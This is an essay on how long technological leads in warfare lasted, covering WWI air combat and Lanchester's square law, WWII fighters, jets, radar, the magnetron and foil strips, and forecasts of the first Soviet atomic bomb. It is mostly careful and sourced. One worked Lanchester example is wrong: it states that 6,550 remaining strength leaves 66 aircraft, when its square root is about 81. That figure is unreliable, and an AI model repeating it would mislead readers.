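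Finally, the British chose to fight over German territory. Trenchard believed that aircraft were poor at defence and called for a "relentless and incessant offensive". His crews therefore flew within range of German anti-aircraft guns, which brought down 75 aircraft that month, in addition to any losses to the Albatros. A British pilot with a damaged engine was taken prisoner, while a German pilot with the same damage could land and fly again the next day.

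Marr defends the offensive in general, because it kept German fighters away from the aircraft directing British artillery. He criticises Trenchard and the army's commander, Douglas Haig, for pressing on in early 1917 although they knew the Germans had better aircraft and that British training was inadequate. They responded to losing air superiority by planning an even more vigorous offensive.

Trenchard had also insisted on attacking over the Somme in 1916. Training was no better then, but the Allies had better fighters and their losses were lower. The German lead in aircraft therefore best explains why the disaster came in the spring of 1917, while poor training and the insistence on attacking explain much of its size. Nobody can divide the losses precisely among these causes, and analysts had the same difficulty separating skill from technology in the 1991 Gulf War.

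### Lanchester's square law

In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a mathematical model of combat, with air fighting in mind. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of its units times the *square* of their number, so a force with better units can easily lose to a larger one.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that one side has A aircraft and the other has B. Each aircraft on side A destroys a enemy aircraft per day, and each on side B destroys b. Then the two sides lose aircraft at the rates

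dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves a × A × dA = b × B × dB. Integrating both sides gives

a × A² − b × B² = constant.

If the constant is positive, B reaches zero first and side A wins; if it is negative, side B wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force shoots more and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

If 100 aircraft fight 130 opponents and are each 1.5 times as good, the larger force still wins. A force's strength here is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, so the better force has a strength of 1.5 × 100² = 15,000 and the larger force has 1 × 130² = 16,900. All 100 of the better aircraft are lost, while about 44 of the 130 survive, which is the square root of the 1,900 difference in strength. The better force could have held off at most 122 opponents.

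The result changes if the larger force arrives in pieces. Suppose that the 100 better aircraft destroy 65 opponents and then meet the other 65. Each group subtracts only 65² = 4,225 from the better force's strength, leaving 15,000 − 8,450 = 6,550, which corresponds to 66 surviving aircraft. The Jastas tried to do roughly this by gathering their fighters and attacking isolated British formations.

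Slow fielding weakens a lead in the model as well. MacKay shows that a mixed force fights at the average quality of its units. If only 20 of the 100 aircraft are the new type and the rest are ordinary, the average quality is 1.1, and 105 ordinary opponents are enough to win.

The history blog Airminded explains the reasoning behind the square law. In hand-to-hand fighting, a soldier can attack only the man next to him, so most of a large army must wait its turn. With weapons that work at a distance, everyone can fight at once. The law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy, aims its fire and switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. It also assumes that quality stays the same, that neither side receives reinforcements and that nobody retreats.

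When only a few units can fight at a time, or when they fire blindly into an area, a linear law applies, and strength is quality times number. The same 100 aircraft then have a strength of 150 against 130 and win with about 13 left, so which side wins depends on which law applies.

MacKay considers a small force with much better weapons facing many opponents, a case that resembles the air war over Arras. The small force easily finds its many targets, but its opponents cannot all get into position to fire. The early fighting may then follow the linear law even though everyone is aiming.

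Tests against real battles have given mixed results. In the best-known success, J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the square law matched the daily strength of the American force at the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a later analysis in which the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the Iwo Jima data, but the linear law accounted for 90 percent and a logarithmic version for 94 percent. When a force shrinks steadily over 36 days, several quite different curves will fit it well. The same article reports that the basic laws failed for the battle of Kursk in 1943. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to chance events in combat.

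Researchers have also estimated the exponent from data instead of assuming it is 2. MacKay reports that the best-fitting values vary enormously from battle to battle, and concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. One analysis of many battles gives an exponent of about 0.7, which would make numbers matter less than quality and reverse the result of the example.

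Evidence from air combat also counts against Lanchester's square law. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) compared daily losses in 1940 with the number of flights each side made. In its best fit, British losses rose roughly as the 1.2 power of the number of German flights, and German losses as the 0.9 power of the same number. Under the square law, German losses should have depended on how many British fighters were flying. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) examined losses from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. It found an asymmetry between attackers and defenders, and concluded that air combat does not follow the square law.

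The equations still give a rough check on April 1917. If the British lost four aircraft for every German one while flying 1.25 times as many fighters, each German fighter was about five times as effective as a British one. If we count all aircraft on both sides, the factor is about seven. The Albatros had twice the guns and moderately better performance, but these cannot explain such a large gap, so "quality" in Lanchester's formula also has to include the pilots, the anti-aircraft guns, the telephone network and which side of the lines the fight took place on.

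### What the leads were worth

Air forces did their most valuable work for the artillery. Crews photographed enemy positions, located enemy guns and corrected the fire of their own batteries. Fighters mattered because they protected these crews and stopped enemy crews from doing the same work. In early 1916 German patrols kept French aircraft from seeing many of the preparations for the attack on Verdun. During the Allied advance in the last hundred days of the war, according to Marr, British aircraft detected 80 percent of the artillery's targets.

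A lead in fighters also saved lives, though few compared with the losses in the ground war. Between January and May 1917, the RFC lost 708 aircraft and had 1,014 casualties, including 473 men killed in action. The British had more than 150,000 casualties in the ground battle at Arras alone.

The results of the big offensives depended more on artillery, infantry tactics and reserves than on air superiority. The British controlled the air when they attacked on the Somme on 1 July 1916, but they suffered about 57,000 casualties that day and did not break through. In April 1917 they were losing badly in the air, but on the first day at Arras their infantry made one of its largest advances since trench warfare began.

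The strongest case for a decisive effect comes from March 1918, when Germany launched its last great offensive in the west. The RFC was outnumbered at first, but within days it had gained some control of the air and was attacking troops on the ground. The historian David Jordan, whom Marr cites, considers these operations arguably the most important factor in stopping the German offensives of that spring, but admits that this is hard to quantify. Reports from the time are poor evidence; one low-flying pilot, for example, thought he had killed at least 500 men.

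Even if Jordan is right, this was an achievement of air power in general, and a lead of a few months in fighter design was only part of it. Over the previous winter the RFC had built up a force of 2,620 aircraft, more than half of them fighters. In the last months of the war, when Germany had the D.VII, British air casualties rose above those of April 1917, but the Allies still won. The armistice required Germany to surrender 1,700 aircraft and specifically named the D.VII.

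## Aircraft and radar from 1935 to the Korean War

In 1935 the fastest fighters in British squadrons were biplanes with a top speed of about 230 mph. By the end of 1950 American and Soviet pilots were fighting over Korea in jets that flew almost three times as fast. As in the First World War, a fighter with a clear advantage rarely kept it for more than a year. Radar was different in that a rival could need years to build a comparable set but could often learn to jam or detect one within months.

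### Rearming too early

When aircraft are improving quickly, a government that buys a large fleet early may lead for a year or two and then go to war with obsolete planes. This happened to the Soviet Union with the Polikarpov I-16, a small monoplane with retractable wheels. It entered service around the beginning of 1935, when most air forces still flew biplanes, and reached about 280 mph. Soviet pilots took it to the Spanish Civil War in late 1936 and easily outran the German biplanes. Germany's Messerschmitt Bf 109 joined its first squadrons in early 1937, about two years after the I-16 entered service.

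The Soviet Union kept building thousands of I-16s, and the I-16 was still its standard fighter in 1940. Better engines had raised the plane's speed to about 300 mph, but by 1941 the newest Bf 109 could fly at about 380 mph. Three Soviet replacements first flew in early 1940, too late to re-equip most squadrons before Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet air force counted about 1,200 aircraft lost on the first day of the invasion. About 800 of them were on the ground, where a modern fighter would have been just as vulnerable, so surprise explains more of that day's losses than obsolescence does.

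Britain was partly lucky to place its first large orders for Hurricanes and Spitfires in June 1936, just as designers were settling on the fast monoplane. Around the same time it bought more than 2,000 Fairey Battles, slow single-engined bombers that the Germans shot down in large numbers over France in May 1940.

### A new engine for the Spitfire

British pilots first met the Focke-Wulf Fw 190 over France in September 1941. It outperformed the Spitfire V, then the main British fighter, in almost everything except tight turns. The RAF could measure the gap the following summer, after a German pilot landed an intact Fw 190 in Wales by mistake. The Fw 190 was 20 to 35 mph faster than the Spitfire V, depending on height, and it climbed, dived and rolled better.

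The Spitfire IX began operations in late July 1942, about ten months after that first encounter. In the same trials, its speed was within about 8 mph of the Fw 190's at every height. It differed from the Spitfire V mainly in its engine. Air thins with altitude, so an engine needs a supercharger, a pump that compresses the incoming air. The new Merlin 61 compressed the air twice and cooled it before it reached the cylinders. This gave the Spitfire IX about 300 more horsepower than the Spitfire V at 30,000 feet.

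Fitting a better engine was quicker than designing a new fighter because most of the design stayed the same. Supermarine, the maker, had to lengthen the nose, enlarge the cooling system and fit a four-bladed propeller, but the factories could keep most of their tools, and pilots and mechanics already knew the aircraft. The original Spitfire took almost two and a half years to go from first flight to squadron service. A Spitfire first flew with the Merlin 61 in September 1941, and the Mark IX, which used that engine, was in service less than a year later.

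Supermarine's more thorough redesigns took longer. The Spitfire VIII, which the company redesigned around the same engine, did not reach squadrons until 1943. The Spiteful, intended as the Spitfire's successor, first flew in June 1944, and Supermarine built only 19. The RAF had ordered the Mark IX as a stopgap, but factories produced more than 5,000.

This shortcut depended on work that Britain had begun before it knew about the Fw 190. Rolls-Royce had developed the Merlin 61 for a high-altitude bomber and was already testing it in a Spitfire when the German fighter appeared. The airframe also had to handle the extra weight and power. If either had been missing, the German lead would probably have lasted much longer than ten months.

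German fighters kept their lead over those most British pilots flew even after the Spitfire Mark IX entered service. During the raid on Dieppe on 19 August 1942, only four of nearly fifty Spitfire squadrons had the Mark IX, and the RAF lost about twice as many aircraft as the Germans did.

### The first jets

Germany flew the first turbojet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, on 27 August 1939. Britain's first, the Gloster E.28/39, flew nearly 21 months later, on 15 May 1941. But both countries first sent jets into action in the last week of July 1944, so Germany's head start had disappeared by the time jets entered combat.

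Germany still had a much better fighter. The Messerschmitt Me 262 could reach about 540 mph, while the first version of the British Gloster Meteor reached about 415. The two never fought each other. The RAF used its Meteors against flying bombs over England and at first kept them out of German-held territory so that the enemy could not capture one. In November 1945 a specially prepared Meteor set a world record of 606 mph.

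The Me 262 was faster than every Allied piston-engined fighter, by about 100 mph in most cases, but it had little effect on the war. Germany built about 1,400 and got only a few hundred into combat units. The plane flew under jet power in July 1942, but its engines were not ready for mass production until 1944. Germany lacked the nickel and chromium for heat-resistant turbine blades, so the engine makers used poorer steels. Their engines lasted roughly 10 to 25 hours, while the British Meteor's first engine could run for 180 hours between overhauls.

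By then Germany was also short of trained pilots. Allied bombing of its fuel plants from May 1944 had reduced flying training, and the new jets were difficult to handle, particularly if an engine failed. The Allies needed no new equipment to counter the jets. Their fighter pilots learned to wait near the airfields and attack the jets during takeoff and landing, when they were slow and could not accelerate quickly.

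One of the largest jet attacks took place on 18 March 1945, when 37 Me 262s met 1,221 American bombers and 632 escorting fighters. The Germans shot down 12 bombers and one fighter and lost three jets. That was an excellent exchange for the Germans, but the Americans lost only 1 percent of their bombers. To match the escorts alone, each jet would have had to be 17 times as good as an escort fighter under Lanchester's linear law and about 290 times as good under his square law.

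### British engines in Soviet fighters

After the war the Soviet Union had captured German jet engines and the engineers who knew how to build them, but it had nothing as powerful as the Rolls-Royce Nene. The Nene produced about 5,000 pounds of thrust, roughly two and a half times as much as one of the Me 262's engines. In 1946 the British government agreed to sell Nenes to the Soviet Union, and it delivered 25 of them, along with 30 smaller Derwents, in 1946 and 1947. Soviet engineers copied the Nene and then improved it.

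The MiG-15, built around this engine, first flew on 30 December 1947. Its American counterpart, the F-86 Sabre, had flown three months earlier. Both had swept-back wings, which delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound, and both design teams had used captured German research on them. Britain had sold the engine but had no comparable fighter in service until it acquired Canadian-built Sabres in 1953.

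Soviet pilots began flying MiG-15s over Korea on 1 November 1950. The MiGs were about 100 mph faster than the straight-winged American jets there. The United States sent Sabres, which first fought MiGs on 17 December, less than seven weeks later. American squadrons had been flying the Sabre since 1949, so the United States only had to move an existing aircraft across the Pacific. If it had needed to design a new fighter, the Soviet lead could have lasted for years.

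The two fighters were close to equal. The MiG climbed faster and could fly higher, and its cannon did more damage per hit. The Sabre was more stable at high speed, dived faster and had a better gunsight. Even after the Sabre arrived, there were too few of them to protect every bomber. In October 1951 MiGs shot down or wrecked most of a small formation of American B-29s, and the United States stopped sending these bombers over north-western Korea by day.

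American pilots claimed 792 MiGs for the loss of 78 Sabres in air combat, a ratio of about ten to one. A later American review reduced this to about seven to one. Some historians who compared both sides' records put it at two to one or less, and the Soviet Union claimed that its own pilots had come out ahead. As in 1917, pilots overclaimed, and when a damaged aircraft crashed on the way home, officials could attribute the loss to something other than combat. Results also depended on who flew the MiGs. Many Soviet pilots were veterans of the Second World War, but the Chinese and North Koreans who flew more of the MiGs later in the war were often beginners. The ratio therefore can't measure the gap between the two aircraft.

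The sale of the Nene jet engine probably saved the Soviet Union a year or more, since its own designers were working on engines of similar power but were well behind. British ministers had approved the sale when the Soviet Union was a recent ally and Britain badly needed export income. Less than four years after deliveries began, British and Commonwealth forces in Korea were fighting an enemy whose jets used copies of British engines.

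### Britain's air-defence system in 1940

Radar detects aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflections. A German inventor, Christian Hülsmeyer, patented an early version in 1904, but governments took little interest until the 1930s. The British scientist Robert Watson-Watt proposed a chain of detection stations in February 1935. According to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), the equipment in the first trial detected a bomber at barely eight miles, which a man with field glasses on the transmitter mast could have matched. Within a few years, the British coastal stations, known as Chain Home, could detect aircraft up to 100 miles away.

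Chain Home measured distance well but direction badly, with errors of up to 12 degrees. At 50 miles, a 12-degree error misplaces an aircraft by more than 10 miles. Staff in a "filter room" at Fighter Command headquarters corrected for this by comparing the distances that neighbouring stations reported. If one station reports a formation at 50 miles and another reports it at 60, the formation must be where circles with those radii, centred on the two stations, cross.

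The filter room passed each corrected track by telephone to the operations rooms, where controllers decided which squadrons to send and guided them by radio. Ground observers tracked the raiders inland because the radar stations faced the sea. This arrangement was later called the Dowding system, after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command.

A formation detected 100 miles away and flying at 200 mph would arrive in 30 minutes, and a Spitfire needed about 10 minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. The warning was usually shorter than 30 minutes, particularly near the Strait of Dover, but it was often long enough for fighters to wait on the ground until controllers needed them. The alternative was to keep patrols in the air. If each flight lasts an hour and a half, keeping one fighter up throughout 15 hours of daylight takes ten flights, most of which would not meet the enemy.

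German radars were more refined. Freya, the German early-warning set, used a shorter wavelength than Chain Home and was mobile. The smaller Würzburg could fix an aircraft's position and height very precisely at ranges up to about 25 miles. In *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, O'Dell attributes some of Germany's early successes against British daylight raids to Freya. Losses of up to 50 percent on such raids drove the RAF to bomb by night from April 1940.

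Germany did not yet have a national system for using radar information. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) finds that German units mostly relied on their own radars, with no central command to combine their information. Brow, a US Air Force officer, attributes the difference between the two countries to what each wanted from radar. Britain feared a repeat of the German bombing of London in the First World War, so its scientists and air force had a definite problem to solve together. German planners expected short offensive wars and gave air defence less attention. Germany was the larger industrial power, but all the radar that Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost only about as much as one battleship.

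German intelligence also misjudged the system. In the summer of 1939 a German airship flew near the British coast to listen for radar signals. Brow gives two explanations for why it learned so little. In one, its receivers covered only the short wavelengths that German radars used. In the other, the Germans detected the long 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini, the head of Luftwaffe signals, couldn't believe that anyone would use such a wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief surveyed Britain's air power and did not mention radar.

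Brow puts Britain's advantage in radar at "approximately nine months in 1940" and describes it as more strategic than technological. The estimate is loose, because he ties it to the Battle of Britain, which by the usual dates lasted less than four months. The lead lasted about two years if it is counted from 1938, when the first Chain Home stations were working, to the autumn of 1940, when German controllers first used radar to guide a night fighter to a bomber. But Germany's ground radars were never worse than Britain's during this period, so a comparison of the sets alone would show no British lead.

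Chain Home's range of 100 miles was longer than that of the German Freya, although Brow says that the German sets had the longer range. His own figures for the Freya of 1938 are only 40 to 75 kilometres, while O'Dell gives it 75 miles by 1939. The German sets were more precise and more mobile, but in 1940 neither advantage mattered as much as getting a roughly correct report to the right squadron within a few minutes.

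### The magnetron and its capture

A radar's precision depends on how narrow a beam it can form. The width of the beam, in radians, is roughly

θ ≈ λ / D,

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the antenna. A bomber can carry an antenna about one metre wide. At the 1.5-metre wavelength of the first British airborne radars, such an antenna spreads its beam over about 86 degrees. At 10 centimetres the beam narrows to about 6 degrees, which is narrow enough to tell a town from the fields around it. But in 1939 nobody had a transmitter that was powerful enough at 10 centimetres and small enough for an aircraft.

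John Randall and Harry Boot built a cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham in February 1940. It was a block of copper with several hollow chambers around a central space. A magnet made electrons circle in the central space, and as they passed the openings of the chambers they made radio waves build up inside, much as blowing across the mouth of a bottle produces a note. By 1942 the RAF had 10-centimetre radars in night fighters, which flew over Britain, where the Germans were unlikely to capture them.

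Bomber Command wanted the magnetron for H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground beneath the aircraft. The Germans were certain to shoot down some of the bombers carrying it over Germany, and the magnetron's solid copper block was hard to destroy. When the British tested explosive charges on it, recognisable pieces survived. They tried to build H2S with a less secret transmitter, but it was too weak. Radiomuseum's *German Multi-Cavity Magnetrons* reports that the British cancelled the contract for that version on 15 July 1942 and then authorised the magnetron version for use over Europe. Bomber Command first used it on 30 January 1943. Three nights later the Germans shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam and found the radar in the wreck.

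Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, uses the minutes of the committee that directed the German response to trace its work. The committee first met on 22 February 1943, less than three weeks after the crash. It ordered six exact copies of the British radar. Bauer defends this as the fastest course because the British design was proven and captured parts would fit the copies. The committee also ordered two kinds of receiver. The simpler one, Naxos, showed where a 10-centimetre signal was coming from, and the more sensitive Korfu also measured its wavelength.

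German engineers could copy a magnetron within weeks, but industry could not produce many. Telefunken, the electronics company that led the work, had delivered four by 19 May. Production rose to about ten a week in July. Then Allied bombs destroyed the main factory around the beginning of September, and in December the supply was only five a month. The Germans also lacked cobalt for permanent magnets and took some magnets for their copies from crashed Allied aircraft.

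Bauer concludes that German scientists understood the technology well, and that bombing and a shortage of engineers held Germany back. His production figures support this for the period after the capture, but they don't explain why Germany had done so little with 10-centimetre radar in the three years before. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was shocked at how far ahead the British were, and said he had hoped that "even if we were behind we could be in the same race".

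A German night-fighter radar with a magnetron reached squadrons only in the last months of the war, and about 25 sets saw service. Britain had fielded its equivalent three years earlier, in 1942. Germany had a receiver that could detect the British signals much sooner than it had a comparable radar. In the autumn of 1943, a test receiver on a tower near Berlin picked up the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away.

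O'Dell says night fighters began to carry Naxos in November 1943, but the committee's minutes for 5 April 1944, as Bauer reads them, record 30 sets of the fighter version as available but not yet with the forces. The minutes are closer to the events, but squadrons may have flown with trial sets that the minutes do not mention. Germany therefore took between ten and fifteen months after the first H2S raid to put this countermeasure into its fighters. The ground receivers were ready earlier and may have done more harm, because British crews tended to leave H2S on for the whole flight. At least once, German stations tracked bombers that were only 40 miles from the English coast. In July 1944 the RAF's signals staff recommended that crews keep the radar off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

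The magnetron had a greater and faster effect at sea. In the autumn of 1942 German submarines began to carry receivers that detected the older 1.5-metre radar on British aircraft, so they could dive before an attack. Churchill recalls in *The Hinge of Fate* that fewer submarines were then sunk and shipping losses rose. Aircraft with 10-centimetre radar, which those receivers could not detect, entered service in the spring of 1943. Germany lost 41 submarines in May and withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic routes. The naval version of Naxos, which could detect the new radar, did not come into general use until the autumn, so the Allies had a lead of about six months when it was most useful. Long-range aircraft, more escort ships and broken German codes also contributed to the victory in May.

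### How quickly each side found an answer

The same exchange took place with many other devices. Knickebein, for example, guided German bombers to British cities with two radio beams. A pilot flew along the first beam and dropped his bombs where the second crossed it. British aircraft picked up the beams in June 1940, two months before the large raids began, and British jamming was disrupting them by that winter.

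Gee and Oboe were British navigation systems that used radio signals from stations in England. Lichtenstein was the first German radar for night fighters, and SN-2 was its successor. Most of the dates in the table come from O'Dell.

| Device | First wide use | Effective countermeasure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein (German) | August 1940 | British jamming, from November 1940 | about 3 months |
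| Lichtenstein (German) | February 1942 | Foil strips, July 1943 | about 17 months |
| Gee (British) | March 1942 | German jamming, August 1942 | about 5 months |
| Oboe (British) | December 1942 | German jamming, January 1944 | about 13 months |
| H2S (British) | January 1943 | Naxos in night fighters, November 1943 or later | 10 months or more |
| Foil strips (British) | July 1943 | SN-2 in most night fighters, early 1944 | about 6 months |

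Some of these countermeasures worked only partly. Gee still worked over the North Sea after Germany began to jam it, so bombers could keep flying in a tight stream. Germany jammed Oboe within a week of recovering a set from a crashed aircraft, and the proportion of accurate bombs fell from 90 percent to under 25 percent. But the British had expected this and already had versions ready on other wavelengths. They kept the old signal running as a decoy, and the Germans went on jamming it for more than six months. A leader can keep most of its lead after a rival learns how its technology works if it has already prepared a replacement.

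### The foil that both sides held back

Radar operators can mistake a cloud of metal strips for an aircraft, and a few pounds of metallised paper could imitate a bomber. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is half as long as the wave, and at that length even thin foil gives a strong echo. The Würzburg radars that guided German guns and night fighters used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, so the strips had to be about 27 centimetres long. Strips of that length also worked well enough against the Lichtenstein radar, which used a wavelength of 61 centimetres.

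The British called the strips Window. Churchill writes that his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, had him suggest the idea to a government committee in 1937, and that successful tests followed in early 1942. Bomber Command wanted to use it at once. Fighter Command wanted to wait for a countermeasure, because the Germans could copy Window after a single raid and use it to blind British radars.

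Germany had independently reached the same point with its own strips, called Düppel. O'Dell says the results of tests in 1942 alarmed Göring so much that he forbade further experiments, even on defences against the strips. The ban can't have been complete, because the German timeline in the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Düppel considerations* includes an order in December 1942 to develop countermeasures and a test report in January 1943. Göring's secrecy probably slowed this work by limiting who could know about it. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the two sides held back for similar reasons.

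Each side was therefore trying to hide something the other already knew. But each had to weigh the gain from using the strips first against the loss if the enemy replied in kind, and that balance changed during the war. In 1940 Germany was the side with the bombers, and Britain depended on radar to stop them. By 1943 Britain was sending hundreds of bombers over Germany almost every week, and the German bomber force had shrunk. On 22 June 1943 Churchill convened a meeting that approved Window, on condition that German imitation could no longer endanger the landings in Sicily.

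On the night of 24 July 1943, 746 bombers approached Hamburg and dropped 92 million strips, which produced as many radar echoes as a force of about 11,000 aircraft. Searchlights wandered across the sky, and British listeners heard German controllers tell their pilots they could no longer direct them. The table gives O'Dell's figures for the percentage of bombers lost on that raid and others.

| Raid or period | Bombers lost |
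|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, before foil | 7.2% |
| Hamburg, first raid with foil, 24–25 July 1943 | 1.5% |
| The next three raids on Hamburg | 2.2%, 3.6%, 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August 1943 | about 7% |
| Germany, average for November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Germany, average for January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 11.9% |

If the first raid had lost 7.2 percent of its bombers, as the one in July 1942 did, about 54 would have been lost instead of 11. A single earlier raid is a poor baseline, although O'Dell chose one with similar weather. The attack on Peenemünde took place in bright moonlight, so the losses there don't prove that the foil had already stopped working.

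The Germans recovered first by changing tactics. The foil hid individual bombers but revealed the route of the whole stream, so controllers broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position, and night fighters flew into it and searched by eye. Drawing on existing technical work, German engineers demonstrated a modified Würzburg just over two weeks after Hamburg that used the difference in speed to separate a moving bomber from drifting foil. By early 1944 most night fighters carried SN-2 radar, which worked on a wavelength that the strips did not affect.

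Bomber Command's average loss rate was higher in January 1944 than in the summer of 1942, when it was roughly 5 percent, according to O'Dell's figures. This contradicts Churchill's claim that British losses never returned to their level before Window. The foil strips still protected bombers from radar-guided guns. On the night of 24 March 1944, when strong winds scattered both the strips and the aircraft, guns brought down 50 of the 72 bombers lost.

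The foil may still have been worth using in early 1944, because the heavy losses might have been even heavier without it. O'Dell goes further and argues that electronic warfare was the most important reason the RAF eventually won the night campaign. He relies partly on trials in Denmark in June 1945, in which British bombers defeated a German radar network that the Allied armies had not overrun. The trials removed one rival explanation, the loss of radar stations in France, but they could not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of real operations or the German shortage of fuel and experienced pilots.

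It is harder to judge whether Britain should have used the foil strips in 1942. Britain waited more than a year after the tests and lost bombers that the strips might have saved. But the strips' full effect lasted only a few weeks, and Britain could obtain it only once. Bomber Command had 88 four-engined bombers in January 1942 and 978 by July 1943, so those few weeks protected a much larger attack. Churchill thought he had released the strips at about the right time. Germany used its own strips over England in the winter and spring of 1943–44, when it had few bombers left to protect.

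## Atomic bombs and long-range rockets, 1945 to 1961

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The American lead lasted four years and six weeks, but nearly every American who made a forecast had expected it to last longer. In the late 1950s American officials made the opposite mistake and worried about a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

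Soviet leaders kept their test secret. Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on its discovery, recounts that an American weather plane picked up radioactive traces between Japan and Alaska on 3 September. The traces set off the 112th alert in a detection system that had been running routinely only since that spring. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Without those flights, he might have kept believing in the American monopoly long after it had ended.

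### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different forecasts in three months of 1945 for when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects these and many others, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) covers the CIA's forecasts.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
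| Groves | September 1945 | about 10 years | 1955 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | late 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | a range of dates | 1950–53 |
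| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years | 1952, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | a most probable date | mid-1953 |

Groves's figure of 20 years was about five times too long. Like Wilbur Wright, he judged his rivals by the difficulties he had faced himself. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by only about two years. Vandenberg was the only person in the table who guessed too early, and within six months he had changed his estimate to five years.

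The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic test became less accurate as its analysts narrowed it. They began with a range of 1950 to 1953, then settled on mid-1953, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and, according to Burr, again on 20 September, three weeks after it.

Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) says that only the Air Force correctly predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb. Gordin finds that the Air Force favoured early dates, which suited its role in delivering atomic bombs, while the Navy favoured late ones. But Burr includes a July 1949 joint estimate from Air Force intelligence files that agrees with the CIA's. Some Air Force officers may have been right, but their view did not become the official one.

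### Uranium and factories

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate, or plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Both require a lot of uranium and an industry to process it. Groves accepted that Soviet scientists could work out the physics in a few years, but he did not believe that Soviet factories could produce the material for a bomb that quickly.

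American industrialists had encouraged him in this when they spoke to Groves and other officials in May and June 1945 (Houghton, 2014, in *(W)Archives*). An official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, recalled that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through millions of very fine barriers, would take at least ten. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if it had received all the American blueprints in 1945. He pointed out that the diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 drawings.

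The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not depend on a diffusion plant. DuPont's estimate of four or five years for a plant like Hanford was more relevant, and it was not far wrong. The first large Soviet plutonium reactor reached full power in June 1948, less than three years after Hiroshima, and the bomb followed 14 months later.

Groves had another reason for confidence, which he could not make public. Through a joint trust with Britain, he had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The best ore available to the United States was at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. But prospectors had hardly looked for uranium before the war, because it had few uses beyond yellow pigment. Once governments wanted it, they found it was fairly common.

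The CIA had evidence of this by early 1947. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury writes that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and that so much pure calcium could have no other use. The analysts worked out that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two large reactors, but dismissed the idea because prewar geological surveys showed too little uranium to supply them.

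A report of 1 June 1947 assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, just started a small experimental reactor, as the United States had in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the report set January 1950, 31 months away, as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, but it worked very well in this calculation. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb 32 months later. If the analysts had known that date, the same method would have given August 1949. The match is partly luck, since the two programmes had different problems. Even so, the analysts' main mistake was to underestimate how far the Soviet Union had already come.

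### Why the shorter forecasts did better

People with more access to secrets generally predicted that the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb. Groves, who knew about the uranium monopoly and every part of the industrial effort, gave the longest forecast. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war knew how good they were and focused on the science.

Gordin argues that the physicists' forecast was closer than Groves's, but for the wrong reason. The shortages Groves predicted were real and slowed the Soviet project more than anything else did. But he failed to allow for Stalin's power to seize factories from Eastern Europe and deprive the civilian economy to pay for a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, cites official figures that more than 600,000 people worked on it in 1951.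 About half were looking for uranium or mining it, some 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe.

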